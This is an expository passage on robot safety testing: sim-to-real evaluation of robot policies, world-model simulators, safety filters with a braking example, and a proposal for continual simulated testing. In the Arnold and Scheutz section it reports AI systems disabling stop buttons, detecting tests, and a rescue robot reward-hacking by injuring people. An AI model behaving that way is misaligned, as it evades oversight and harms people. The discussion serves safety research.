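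These figures are too uncertain to justify three decimal places. Each policy's success rate for one kind of change comes from only about 45 real rollouts, so the 95% margin of error can reach about 15 percentage points either way. Two policies a few percentage points apart could swap ranks by chance, and with only five policies, one such swap moves $\rho$ by 0.1.

The last row of the table shows a common remedy. Because the policies had learned from real images, they were trained a little further on examples from the simulator before being tested there. Ten examples per task gave the best agreement between simulated and real results. With twenty, the policies started to overfit to the simulator, and their pattern of weaknesses there matched the real one less well than with no extra training.

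Jain and colleagues rely on the same remedy. PolaRiS builds a scene from a few minutes of video by fitting many small coloured discs until the rendered views match the footage, a technique called Gaussian splatting. A physics engine simulates the contacts. In their preprint, they compared VLAs in six real scenes and simulated copies of them, with 20 real and 50 simulated rollouts per policy and scene. Without extra training, the correlation between simulated and real results was too low to rank the policies. After training on about 350 simulated examples from 15 other scenes, it averaged 0.9. The later conference version, *POLARIS*, reports an average of 0.83, based on 600 real and over 93,000 simulated rollouts. The large number of simulated rollouts makes the simulated success rates very precise but does not make the real ones any more precise.

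The remedy complicates safety testing because the extra training changes the policy, so the version tested in the simulator is no longer the one that will run on the robot. This matters little when comparing policies that have all had the same extra training. But a release decision applies to one particular version, and the extra training could remove a weakness that the original still has.

In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) managed without this step. Their system builds scenes from video much as RobotArena ∞ does. They tested five policies on four easier tasks. They also trained three of those policies on 50 real demonstrations per task and tested them on three harder tasks. The correlation averaged 0.911 and the MMRV 0.018. When they ran the same policies in PolaRiS without the extra simulated training, the average correlation was about 0.6 lower. One policy that stacked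 dishes successfully in every real run never succeeded in PolaRiS. The comparison is somewhat unfair to PolaRiS, whose developers had already found that it needs the extra training, but it shows how much a published correlation can depend on the procedure used with the simulator.

Jain and colleagues also tested LIBERO, the benchmark from which Kim had learned so little about GR00T. Nearly all their policies succeeded in 90% to 95% of LIBERO runs, though the same policies ranged from poor to good on real robots. A test that almost every policy passes can't distinguish good policies from bad ones, even if its physics is perfect.

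### Learned world models as test environments

A learned world model can replace the physics engine. It uses the current camera images and the robot's next movements to generate the images that should follow. The policy receives these images as if they came from real cameras and chooses its next movements, and the cycle repeats. Nobody has to build shapes or enter friction values, because the model has learned from video how scenes change. This makes world models attractive for simulating things that physics engines handle badly, such as cloth and people.

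The most detailed example is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025). The researchers, at Google DeepMind, trained Google's video generator, Veo 2, further on recordings of robots. The adapted model generates matching views for the four cameras of a two-armed robot. They tested eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Each generated run lasted eight seconds, and people judged whether it had succeeded. The whole project included more than 1,600 real trials.

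In familiar scenes, Veo ranked the eight versions accurately, and the simulated success rates rose with the real ones but were lower. For unfamiliar scenes, the researchers used an image-editing model to change the first picture, for example by adding a toy or putting a coloured cloth behind the objects, and then built the same scenes with real props. For the best policy, Veo correctly predicted that extra objects on the table would lower its success rate the least, a new background more, and an unfamiliar object to pick up the most. Over the four kinds of change (counting small and large extra objects separately), the correlation was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06. The generated videos also showed why the policy failed. When the instruction was to put a pink brush in a bowl, the arm reached for a banana, which had been in the policy's training data.

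Choromanski and colleagues then used the system to look for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard, such as a knife, a hot object or a person's hand, and paired each with an instruction that was ambiguous in that scene. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, discarded scenarios in which the danger was obvious from the picture or the instruction alone. In one scene, the robot was told to grab a red block quickly, and its simulated gripper touched a person's hand on the way. In another, the robot closed a laptop with scissors still lying on it. When the researchers recreated these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way.

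World models are useful for this kind of test because running it on a real robot could injure someone's hand. However, the study provides only examples as evidence. It doesn't report how many scenarios were tested, how many predicted dangers were false alarms, or how many real dangers the model missed. Counting the missed dangers would require running the real robot in scenes that looked safe in the generated video and recording the failures. Without that count, the model's recall is unknown, and finding no dangers in simulation can't support a claim that the policy is safe.

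Some of the misses may be systematic, as with the blind spots that Waymo's Driver, Simulator and Critic could share. A world model learns from recordings, as the policy does, whereas a physics engine gets its rules from mechanics. If the recordings contain few wet bottles slipping out of a gripper, the policy may grip a wet bottle too loosely, and the world model may show the grip holding. In the Veo study, the familiar scenes resembled the training data of both the policy and the video model. Models from the Gemini family also edited the scenes, filtered the dangerous scenarios and wrote captions for Veo's original training videos.

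The study didn't test for such shared blind spots, so this remains an inference. The successful predictions in edited scenes are evidence against the worst case, because they show that the video model can handle objects the policy hasn't encountered. But a plush toy on the table is an easy case. Choromanski and colleagues report that contact with small objects is still a problem, and that objects sometimes appear out of nowhere during a grasp.

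In *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026), by contrast, the simulated scores were slightly higher than the real ones. The two correlated strongly on all four tasks, but the 20 starting positions for each task came from the simulator's own training distribution, which is the most favourable choice. When Jain and colleagues tested an open video model called Ctrl-World in more varied scenes, it often generated impossible events during contact and ranked the policies badly, with an MMRV of 0.22. World models are improving quickly and that result is a year old, but it shows that success in narrow scenes may not carry over to varied ones.

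### Why a high correlation is not evidence of safety

The developers of these simulators mostly want to know which of several policies is best, and correlation is a sensible measure for that. It doesn't matter for this purpose if the scores are slightly too high for every policy. But someone who has to approve a release often has only one policy to consider, and needs to know whether it fails rarely enough. A correlation between policies doesn't measure that, as the example with rates 30 points too high shows.

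In one SimFoundry task, three policies had to put away a marker. They succeeded in 4%, 20% and 0% of simulated runs, but in 48%, 60% and 32% of real ones. The simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.915, even though the simulator greatly underestimated how often each policy would succeed. A developer who relied on the simulated rates would have rejected policies that worked about half the time.

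The size of the error varies even within this one simulator, so subtracting a fixed amount can't correct it. When the robot had to clear a table, one policy succeeded in 28% of simulated runs and 8% of real ones. When it had to put a marker in a cup, most simulated and real rates were identical. Over all 29 combinations of policy and task that Ranawaka and colleagues report, the simulated rate was off by an average of 17 percentage points. It was too high in seven combinations and too low in most of the others, and nobody could have used the correlation to predict which way it would be wrong for a new task.

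The *Practical Recipe* study also suggests that policies' rankings are more stable than their success rates. In one REALM task, where the robot had to put a banana in a box, replacing the banana with corn, a courgette, a hot dog, a carrot or a cucumber changed how often the policies succeeded but not their order. This is reassuring for anyone choosing between policies, but a safety case needs the success rates.

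A high correlation can also easily arise by chance when there are few policies. The three harder SimFoundry tasks had only three policies each. If simulated and real scores were unrelated and normally distributed, three policies would still give a correlation of 0.88 or more about one time in six. The correlation for a single task is therefore weak evidence, though an average over seven tasks is stronger.

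Success rates also don't measure how much harm a run does. A run in which the robot delivers its box after brushing past a worker may count as a success, so a simulator could rank policies perfectly by success rate and still put the most dangerous one first.

A simulator can predict a robot's success rate exactly and still miss every real failure. Suppose a warehouse robot drops its load on one floor in ten in the simulator because it handles dusty concrete badly. The real robot handles dust well but drops its load on a different tenth of the floors, the ones with a metal ramp. Both succeed 90% of the time. The developer fixes the dust problem, gets a perfect score in the simulator and releases a robot that still drops its load on ramps. To detect this mismatch, researchers have to compare simulated and real outcomes under each condition.

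### The LeoRover study

*Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, October 2026) compares simulated results with real ones. The robot, a small wheeled LeoRover, follows a track marked with coloured tape. A neural network trained on 16,048 images uses the front camera's picture to set the robot's speed and rate of turn. A run counts as a failure if the robot leaves the track.

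The researchers disturbed the camera image with patches of random noise. Each disturbance, or perturbation, consisted of up to ten small circles and covered less than a tenth of the picture. To find harmful perturbations, they used an evolutionary search, which keeps the best candidates, changes them slightly and tries again. It looked for patches that altered the steering as much as possible while covering as few pixels as possible. Two features made the search more effective:

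- It scored each candidate on 51 images chosen to represent the different situations on the track, so that a perturbation couldn't succeed by exploiting a single picture.
- It favoured the parts of the image that had the most influence on the network's steering.

The search measured only the change in steering, which doesn't always take a robot off the track, so the researchers ran the resulting 600 perturbations in Gazebo, a widely used robot simulator. In the median guided search, 70% of the perturbations made the simulated robot leave the track, compared with 54% for a search without guidance.

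They then chose 60 perturbations for the real robot. In the simulator, 30 of these had caused failures, some quickly and some slowly. The other 30 had seemed harmless and ranged from small to large. The real robot ran once with each. Because the simulator has some randomness, each perturbation had two simulated runs, and Sohail and colleagues compared both with the single real run. This gave 120 comparisons:

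| Simulator | Real robot | Comparisons | What it means for a release decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | 58 | The developer finds a real weakness without risking the hardware and can fix it before release. |
| Fails | Stays on track | 3 | The developer spends time on a problem that the robot doesn't have. The cost is delay. |
| Stays on track | Fails | 28 | The developer sees no problem and may release a robot that fails. |
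| Stays on track | Stays on track | 31 | The developer is right to see no problem, but can't tell these cases from the 28 above. |

Precision was therefore 58 out of 61, or 0.95, and recall was 58 out of 86, or 0.67. The false positive rate, the share of harmless perturbations that set off an alarm, was 3 out of 34, or 0.09. Sohail and colleagues also give an F1 score of 0.79, which combines precision and recall. F1 weights false alarms and missed failures equally, which is rarely appropriate when a failure could injure someone.

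Before the real trials, the developer has only the simulator's results, so the most useful figure for a release decision is how often the real robot fails after a safe simulated run. Calculated from the table, this was 28 of 59 runs, or 47%, with failure meaning that the robot left the track. A failure in this simulator was strong evidence of a real weakness, but after a pass the real robot was only slightly more likely than not to stay on the track. Such a simulator is therefore useful for rejecting policies, but not for approving them.

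The 28 missed failures are counted by simulator run. Each of the 60 perturbations had two simulated runs, so the simulator missed failures for between 14 and 28 different perturbations. The real robot failed with 43 of the 60. The two comparisons for each perturbation share a real run, so they aren't independent, and the study's 120 comparisons provide less information than 120 independent ones would.

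The recall also depends on how the researchers chose their sample. They took equal numbers of simulated failures and passes, whereas about 70% of the original perturbations had failed. With that mix and the same error rates, recall would be about 0.82. If milder conditions caused only one in ten to fail in the simulator, and 47% of simulated passes were still wrong, recall would fall to 0.18. The recall of 0.67 therefore applies to this sample and would not hold for every set of tests.

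Some of the misses may be due more to the tracks than to physics. The simulated track was a large oval with long straights, while the real one was U-shaped with tighter turns, so the real robot had less room to recover from a steering error. Sohail and colleagues use this to explain why the real robot usually failed sooner. It could also explain why the real robot failed in cases where the simulated one recovered. They chose different tracks to see whether the perturbations worked on more than one layout, but this means the study can't separate the effect of layout from that of friction, lighting or camera noise. The criteria for leaving the track also differed slightly between the simulated and real tests.

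A developer would face the same difficulty, since the places where a robot works never exactly match those in the simulator. Perturbations that made the simulated robot fail early also tended to make the real one fail early, with a correlation of 0.62 between the times to failure.

The study covers one robot, one neural network, one task and one kind of disturbance. Noise in a camera image tests the perception part of the gap much more than contact or human behaviour, and the failure measured was leaving a taped track rather than injuring a person. The study doesn't show what the recall would be for an arm that works next to people, which could be higher or lower. A developer can find out only by sampling the conditions that the robot passed in simulation and running them on the hardware. Paired studies that compare only success rates omit this step.

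## How a robot can predict the outcome of an action before taking it

The simulators discussed so far test a policy before release. A simulator can also run while the robot works and check each movement just before the robot makes it.

### The consequence engine

Alan Winfield, a roboticist in Bristol, described an early version of this idea in Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures* (2014). His "consequence engine" simulates the robot, its surroundings and anything moving nearby. Before each decision, it loads the current positions, simulates each available action and rules out those that end badly. The robot's ordinary controller then chooses from the remaining actions. Because the engine only rules out actions, engineers can change the controller, or let it learn, without redesigning the engine.

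*From robot swarms to ethical robots* (Winfield, 2015) gives the example of a robot near a wall and a hole that can go left, go straight on, go right or stand still. In the simulator, going left ends at the wall after 5 centimetres and going straight on ends in the hole after 10, while the other two actions are safe. The engine rules out the first two. A controller designed to move the robot to a destination would then send it right.

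Speed is the main constraint. Winfield's engine ran twice a second and simulated about 30 actions, each ten seconds ahead. That makes 300 simulated seconds in every half second of real time, so the simulator had to run 600 times faster than the world:

$$\frac{30 \times 10\ \text{s}}{0.5\ \text{s}} = 600$$

The simulator, Stage, could do this on a laptop because it is two-dimensional and has simple physics. A more detailed simulator that ran only 20 times faster than real time would simulate ten seconds every half second, which is enough to predict the outcome of one action ten seconds ahead, or of ten actions one second ahead.

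Even the budget of 600 depends on assuming, in each simulation, that the robot will keep doing the same thing for ten seconds. If the robot could switch between 30 actions every half second, it would have $30^{20}$ possible plans (about $3.5 \times 10^{29}$), too many for any computer to try. The engine partly makes up for this assumption by restarting its simulations from updated positions twice a second.

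### The corridor experiment

Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, tested the engine in a corridor 2.2 metres long and one metre wide. They used six e-pucks, which are small wheeled research robots with a top speed of about 10 centimetres per second. One robot had the engine and needed to travel two metres to the far end. The other five stood in for pedestrians looking at their phones. They drove at random and turned away only from nearby obstacles. The engine ruled out any action that brought its robot within 22 centimetres of another robot in the simulation.

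For comparison, the same robot drove straight towards its goal and dodged obstacles using short-range infrared sensors. Blum and colleagues ran each controller 54 times on real robots and 88 times in simulation, with matching starting positions. They measured the "danger ratio", the share of each run that the robot spent within 22 centimetres of another robot. Winfield's summary on Robohub, *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots* (2018), reports that the danger ratio fell from an average of about 20% to about zero with the engine. The robot with the engine took about 50% longer to arrive and drove about 30% further. The paper is slightly more cautious, describing the robot as almost perfectly safe in simulation, with a large but less complete improvement in the real corridor.

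The experiment also showed that predicting further ahead isn't always better. Over a long enough period, almost any action leads to a dangerous encounter, so a robot that looked too far ahead would rule out every action and stand still. Blum and colleagues therefore varied the prediction time between 7.5 and 15 seconds, and shortened it when an action appeared dangerous. They also ignored distant robots and destinations, which reduced the number of simulations to between eight and ten per step.

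The comparison favours the engine in two ways. First, the engine received every robot's position from an overhead motion-capture system, while the simpler controller used infrared sensors that reached only a few centimetres. That controller could not keep 22 centimetres away from anything, so some of the improvement probably came from better sensing. A fairer baseline would have used the same position data without the simulation. Second, the engine simulated the other robots with exactly the control code they were running, and no such code is available for pedestrians. The experiment is good evidence that real-time simulation can work, but weaker evidence about how much it would help among people.

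The veto also fails when every action on the list is dangerous. Blum and colleagues deduct a large penalty from the score of each dangerous action, and the robot takes the action with the highest score. If all the actions lose the same amount, the robot takes the dangerous action that best suits its task. This hardly matters for a seven-centimetre robot, but a forklift truck needs a filter that prevents it from getting into a position where every action is dangerous.

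### Three kinds of safety filter

Modern safety filters usually check only the action that the policy proposes, instead of a list of possible actions. They test whether the robot could still avoid failure after taking it. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) mentions three common ways to build such a filter. Below, $s$ is the state of the robot and its surroundings, $a^{\text{prop}}$ is the action the policy proposes, $\hat f$ is the filter's model of how the state changes, and $F$ is the set of failures, such as collisions.

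A predictive safety filter looks for a complete path to safety that starts with an action as close as possible to the proposed one:

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \|a_0 - a^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad s_{k+1} = \hat f(s_k, a_k), \quad s_k \notin F, \quad s_H \in T$$

The filter looks for a path that starts at the current state $s_0$, runs for $H$ steps, avoids every failure and ends in a safe set $T$. For a cart, $T$ might contain every state in which it is standing still and clear of obstacles. If the proposed action can begin such a path, the filter lets it through unchanged. Otherwise the filter makes the smallest change that allows such a path. The robot carries out only the first action, $a_0$, and then the filter solves the problem again from the new state. This method plans many steps ahead, but it has to solve an optimisation problem at every step, which may take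 too long for a complicated robot.

A control barrier function moves most of that work to the design stage. Engineers define a safety margin $h(s)$ that is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of safety. The filter then limits how quickly the robot may use up the margin:

$$\min_{a} \|a - a^{\text{prop}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(\hat f(s,a)) \ge (1-\alpha)\,h(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1$$

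With $\alpha = 0.1$, the margin can shrink by at most a tenth per step, so a margin that starts positive never becomes negative. The filter is fast because it predicts only one step, but its reliability depends on the choice of $h$. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor choice for a moving cart, since a cart 10 centimetres from a wall at full speed still has a positive margin but is about to crash. A better choice is the distance that would be left after braking to a stop. A small $\alpha$ makes the robot slow down early, while a large one lets it continue until the last moment. *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) reports that values between 0.1 and 0.2 gave the best balance for a robot-arm planner.

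Reachability analysis computes the right margin instead of asking an engineer to guess it. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the equation as follows, with $\hat f$ here for the model:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(\hat f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $\ell(s)$ is the current margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and is negative if a failure has already happened. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the robot will have from now on if it acts to keep that minimum as large as possible. If $V$ is negative, failure is unavoidable, even if nothing has gone wrong yet. In one simulation, a robot arm knocked two blocks while reaching for a third. $V$ became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen over by step 28. At run time, the filter allows the proposed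 action if $V$ would stay above a small threshold, and otherwise substitutes the action that makes $V$ as large as possible.

The traditional way to solve this equation is to compute $V$ on a grid of states. With 100 values per variable, a car described by its position and heading needs a million grid points. An arm with seven joints, each with an angle and a speed, needs $10^{28}$, so engineers have to approximate the answer.

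### The backup manoeuvre

All three filters depend on a manoeuvre that the robot can always fall back on. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, set out the reasoning. Let $\pi_b$ be a backup policy, such as braking, and let $T$ be a set of states that contains no failures and that the robot never leaves while it follows $\pi_b$. The recoverable states are those from which the backup reaches $T$ without a failure on the way:

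$$C = \{\, s_0 : s_0,\dots,s_H \notin F,\ s_H \in T \,\}, \qquad s_{k+1} = \hat f(s_k, \pi_b(s_k))$$

The filter allows an action only if it leads to a state in $C$. Suppose the robot starts in $C$. If the filter allows the next action, the robot stays in $C$. If the filter refuses, the robot takes the first step of the backup manoeuvre. The rest of the manoeuvre still works from there, so the robot is again in $C$. The same argument applies at every later step, so if the model is accurate, the robot never fails, however bad the policy's proposals are.

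A filter without a backup can approve a series of harmless steps that leaves the robot with no safe action. If it checks only that the next two seconds are free of collisions, for example, it might let a cart speed up towards a wall two and a half seconds away. In the predictive filter, the backup is the last part of the path, which must end in $T$. In a barrier filter, the backup ensures that some permissible action always exists, because otherwise the optimisation problem could have no solution when the robot needs one. In reachability analysis, the backup is the action that maximises $V$.

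Even for a cart that only has to brake, the proof depends on the cart braking as well in reality as it does in the model.

### A braking example

Suppose the warehouse robot is driving at 1.8 metres per second towards a pallet one metre away, and the policy proposes to carry on. The filter's backup is to brake. A robot with speed $v$ and braking deceleration $b$ stops within

$$x_{\text{stop}} = \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

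The filter assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s². It calculates a stopping distance of 3.24/4, or 0.81 metres. That leaves 0.19 metres, so the filter approves the action.

The floor is dusty, however, and allows only 1.5 m/s². The robot really needs 3.24/3, or 1.08 metres, so it will hit the pallet even if it brakes at once. It doesn't brake at once, because the filter has just told it to carry on. If the filter waits until exactly 0.81 metres are left, the robot hits the pallet at 0.9 metres per second, half its original speed. In general, for an assumed deceleration $\hat b$ that is higher than the true value $b$, the speed at impact is

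$$v_{\text{hit}} = v\sqrt{1 - b/\hat b}$$

If the true braking is 25% weaker than assumed, the robot hits the pallet at half its original speed. Even if the braking is only 4% weaker, the robot still hits the pallet at a fifth of its original speed.

This error affects all three kinds of filter. The predictive filter finds a path that ends 0.19 metres short of the pallet. A barrier filter that uses the distance left after braking calculates a margin of 0.19 metres, when the true value is −0.08 metres. Reachability analysis gives a positive $V$ for a robot that can no longer avoid the crash. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 checks a second, the barrier filter would still limit the damage by braking immediately, because continuing for one more step would use up nearly half the margin. The robot would then hit the pallet at about 0.5 metres per second.

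In test campaigns, this is called a missed failure. The filter calculated correctly, but somebody entered a wrong number, so more computing would not help.

Delay causes a similar problem on a good floor. The robot keeps moving while its sensors and computer work, so the full stopping distance is $v\tau + v^2/2b$, where $\tau$ is the delay. If the robot updates its picture of the scene nine times a second, as the ILIAD trucks did, a delay of one update adds 20 centimetres, bringing the total to 1.01 metres, so the robot touches the pallet. At the consequence engine's rate of twice a second, this robot would travel 90 centimetres between updates.

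The obvious remedy is to plan for a worse floor. Seo and Bajcsy describe the general form, called robust optimisation, which chooses the action with the best worst-case result:

$$\min_{a}\ \max_{w \in W}\ J\big(f(s,a,w)\big)$$

Here $w$ is a factor the robot can't observe, such as the grip of the floor, $W$ is the set of values it might take, and $J$ measures how bad the outcome is. If the filter assumes the robot can brake at 1.5 m/s², it limits the robot to 1.73 m/s at a distance of one metre, which barely slows it. But if oil could reduce the braking to 0.5 m/s², the limit falls to 1 m/s, and the robot has to move that slowly even in a dry warehouse, in case there is oil. The mathematics doesn't determine which floors are plausible enough to include in $W$, so somebody has to decide.

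### Filters that run inside a learned world model

A filter can use a pallet's position to calculate how far away it is. A spill is harder to handle because nobody can easily write down the distance between an open bag of sweets and a spilled one, or the physics of how the sweets slide inside the bag. Latent safety filters deal with such hazards by doing the reachability calculation inside a learned world model.

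Nakamura and colleagues built a world model for a robot arm that picks up an open bag of Skittles. The model compresses images from two cameras into a latent state, a list of nearly 100,000 numbers, and predicts how this list will change when the arm moves. The researchers labelled recorded images in which sweets had visibly spilled and trained a small neural network to recognise the corresponding latent states. This network's output replaces $\ell$ in the reachability equation. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to approximate $V$ and the safest action. They trained on the world model's predictions, so this stage didn't require any more real spills.

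One test of the filter used a policy that was deliberately trained badly. The policy had learned from demonstrations with a sealed bag, so it lifted the bag by the wrong end. It spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and in three of those four only one sweet fell out. A well-trained policy spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it. Fifteen runs are too few to give precise spill rates, but the improvement for the badly trained policy is large.

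The same filter worked for Skittles bags of other colours but failed with bags of M&M's, which are stiffer and feel more like paper. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the image encoder recognised the new bags as bags, while the part of the model that predicts movement still applied what it had learned from Skittles. This is the same kind of error as the braking error, but an engineer could not fix it by correcting one wrong number, because the error is spread across the weights of a neural network.

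Training the filter also required examples of failure, and 150 of the 1,300 recordings were demonstrations in which the bag spilled. The researchers note that a filter can prevent only outcomes that its world model can predict. Spilling sweets is harmless, but nobody can record 150 examples of a robot crushing a hand, so for the worst injuries a developer would have to rely on dummies, simulations or a model that generalises from milder accidents.

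The filter from Nakamura and colleagues needed a new reachability calculation for each new hazard. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by letting the user specify the forbidden outcome with an image while the robot is running. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies a latent filter to a real Unitree G1 humanoid that must walk around obstacles, and compares the filter's camera-based version before and after fine-tuning.

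### Predictions the model is unsure of

Learned models can make confident predictions about situations that their training data doesn't cover. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows this with a simulated car and a forbidden zone that doesn't appear in the training data. Given actions that would take the car into the zone, the world model predicted that the car would suddenly jump to a safe place. A safety filter that relies on this prediction will let the car drive in.

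Their solution is to treat an uncertain prediction as if it were a failure. They trained several small networks on the same data, five of them for the real robot, each with different random starting values. The networks tend to agree about familiar situations and to disagree about unfamiliar ones. Some outcomes are random even in familiar situations, so the researchers subtract the spread that each network expects on its own. What remains, $u$, measures the model's lack of knowledge. The safety margin then becomes

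$$\tilde\ell(z,u) = \min\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable uncertainty and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. When $u$ exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, so the filter steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations in the same way as it steers it away from spills. If the outcome of the backup action is also too uncertain, the robot halts and asks a person for help.

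The hardware test used the game Jenga, in which the arm has to pull a block out of a tower and put it on top. It replayed 50 recorded sequences of movements that had knocked the tower over. The tower fell again in 82% of the replays with an ordinary latent filter, but in only 8% with the new filter. The new filter overrode the recorded movements more often, 19% of the time compared with 8% for the ordinary filter. This is a convincing result for a difficult task, although the replays measured whether the tower stayed up, not whether the robot could still finish its move.

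The researchers set the threshold $\epsilon$ with a method called conformal prediction. They took recordings of familiar situations and chose $\epsilon$ so that most of them would fall below it. This statistically limits how often the filter wrongly treats a familiar situation as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a dangerous unfamiliar one, because that would require a representative sample of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

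Measuring disagreement wouldn't reveal the danger in the braking example either. If the dusty floor looks the same as the clean one on camera, and all the training data came from clean floors, all five networks will confidently predict that the robot can stop in 0.81 metres.

Seo and Bajcsy address such hidden factors, using the example of a robot that slides a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate. The same movement may deliver the egg properly or flip it over, depending on how much oil is on the spatula. A world model trained on both outcomes predicts a range of results. An ordinary filter assesses the model's standard prediction, which may be too optimistic, while theirs uses the worst outcome within the plausible range. They calibrate that range against recorded data and exclude outcomes that look physically impossible, because the filter would otherwise block almost every action. On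 a real robot arm, this method reduced failures from 44% to 13%. They also used worst-case predictions to choose between several actions proposed by a policy, much as the consequence engine chooses from its list, which raised the success rate from 35% to 70%.

Such a filter could handle the dusty floor if its training data included stops on dusty floors. It would then plan for a deceleration of 1.5 m/s² whenever it couldn't tell the floors apart. If the data contained only clean floors, its range of predictions would be too narrow, and it would repeat the original mistake.

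### Hazards that the model leaves out

A world model can also lose information that the cameras have recorded, because it learns to keep what helps it predict the next latent state, and that may not include the hazard. Mootz and colleagues tested this in simulation with a ball that rolls through a maze. They placed a block at a random position in the camera's view and used braking as the backup.

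One experiment used 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in where a block was, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the world model's latent state gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The block was in the images, but the encoder had discarded it. Adding safety labels to the world model's training helped only a little. A separate encoder, trained on safety labels alone, let the filter distinguish the scenes in 86% of the pairs.

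The researchers had calibrated all the filters to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and on average the filters met that target. But the filter based on the world model's own latent state accepted 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block, compared with 3% for the filter with the separate encoder. Most of the other dangers came from the walls, which didn't move. A filter can therefore have an acceptable average error rate and still miss many cases of one hazard. If that hazard is a crouching person and the others are shelves, the average is a poor measure of safety.

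Poor information also made the filter overcautious. It refused 30% of safe actions, and the ball reached only 39% of its reachable goals. With the separate encoder, the filter refused 16% of safe actions and the ball reached 72% of its goals, the same as with no filter, while runs that ended in contact with a wall fell from 37% to 6%. Unnecessary refusals also affect safety, because people are likely to switch off a filter that keeps stopping the robot for no reason. The results come from a single simulated maze, and the 2% calibration applies to the random pushes in the recorded data, not to actions that a planner chooses. Still, they are a good reason to give the safety filter its own encoder instead of having it share the policy's.

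### Testing a copy of the robot's software while it runs

Safety filters check individual movements. In *The "big red button" is too late*, Arnold and Scheutz (2018) propose checking the system's decisions more broadly, by testing it repeatedly in simulation for as long as it is in use. They criticize the stop button, or "big red button", that other researchers had proposed for AI systems. Much of that work tries to ensure that a system won't learn to avoid or disable its button. Arnold and Scheutz argue that even if this succeeds, somebody still has to notice that the system is behaving badly, and by then it may have done harm.

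They suggest a testing layer, which they call an ethical core, underneath the software that controls the robot. It works as follows:

1. At random intervals, the layer matches a simulator to the robot's current surroundings and makes an exact copy of the control software.
2. The copy runs in the simulator, while the original continues to run the robot.
3. A scenario generator presents the copy with a difficult situation for which the right response is known.
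4. If the copy responds correctly, the layer deletes it and the robot carries on.
5. If the copy fails, the layer stops both versions. A simple shutdown program takes over the motors and brings the robot to an orderly stop.

The control software must not be able to tell that it is being tested. Arnold and Scheutz cite Volkswagen, whose engineers programmed cars to detect emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. They also describe a rescue robot that earns credit for each injured person it reports and learns to injure people so that it can report them. A simulated test might reveal this tendency before the robot hurts anyone, whereas a stop button would help only after the first attack.

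In the braking example, Arnold and Scheutz are right that a supervisor would press the button too late. The filter calculates that the robot has 19 centimetres to spare, and the robot covers that distance in about a tenth of a second, faster than any supervisor can react. On the dusty floor, the robot is already too close to stop when the filter approves the action.

Their proposal doesn't prevent the crash either. The simulator uses the same assumption as the filter, that the robot can brake at 2 m/s² on this floor. The simulated robot drives towards a pallet at 1.8 metres per second, stops after 0.81 metres and passes the test. Repeating the test can't reveal an error that the simulator and the filter share, so the real robot hits the pallet even though the simulated one passes every time.

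The proposal's continual testing works better for detecting changes in what the robot decides to do, as long as the simulator covers the relevant physics. Suppose the policy keeps learning in service and finds that it can deliver more boxes by approaching pallets at 2.1 metres per second. Even with good brakes, the robot now needs 1.10 metres to stop, so the copy hits the simulated pallet and the layer shuts the robot down. A filter that checks every movement would also catch this case, but it could not detect a subtler change, such as a new habit of leaving boxes in front of fire exits.

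The scenario generator could also vary the floor. If the floor limited braking to 1.5 m/s², the simulated copy would crash, and the developers would learn that the robot's usual speed is safe only on a floor with good grip. They still wouldn't know which kind of floor the robot is on. Shutting down every robot that fails on some imaginable floor isn't practical, because every robot would fail on one.

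Arnold and Scheutz acknowledge that passing a test doesn't prove that a system is safe, and that the scenarios have to stay close to what the robot will face. They would prefer systems with explicit principles that engineers can verify in advance, and offer continual testing for systems whose inner workings nobody can inspect. But they are too optimistic about simulators, writing that game engines are already realistic enough to test robots completely before deployment, with almost no changes needed afterwards. The paired studies of robot arms contradict this, since details as small as missing shadows changed how policies behaved. Such details could make the simulated copy fail when the real robot would have been fine, or the reverse. Software that can detect these details might also infer that it is being tested.

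The filter in the example doesn't use the robot's own braking measurements, which its wheel and motion sensors record each time it slows down. If the filter used the weakest braking recorded on that stretch of floor, and a cautious value for floors the robot hadn't tried yet, one gentle stop on the dust would be enough to correct the 2 m/s² figure before the robot next approached a pallet at full speed.

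## How a robot is brought to a stop

A safety filter depends on accurate predictions, so industrial robots also have a simpler safeguard that predicts very little. When a person presses a button or a scanner detects somebody too close, separate hardware stops the motors. This hardware can be the same whether the robot runs a fixed program or a learned policy.

### From the button to the brake

An emergency stop button typically contains two electrical contacts, each in its own circuit. Current flows through both until someone presses the button, which opens the contacts and stops the robot. A cut cable or loose plug also interrupts the current, so these faults stop the robot instead of disabling the button.

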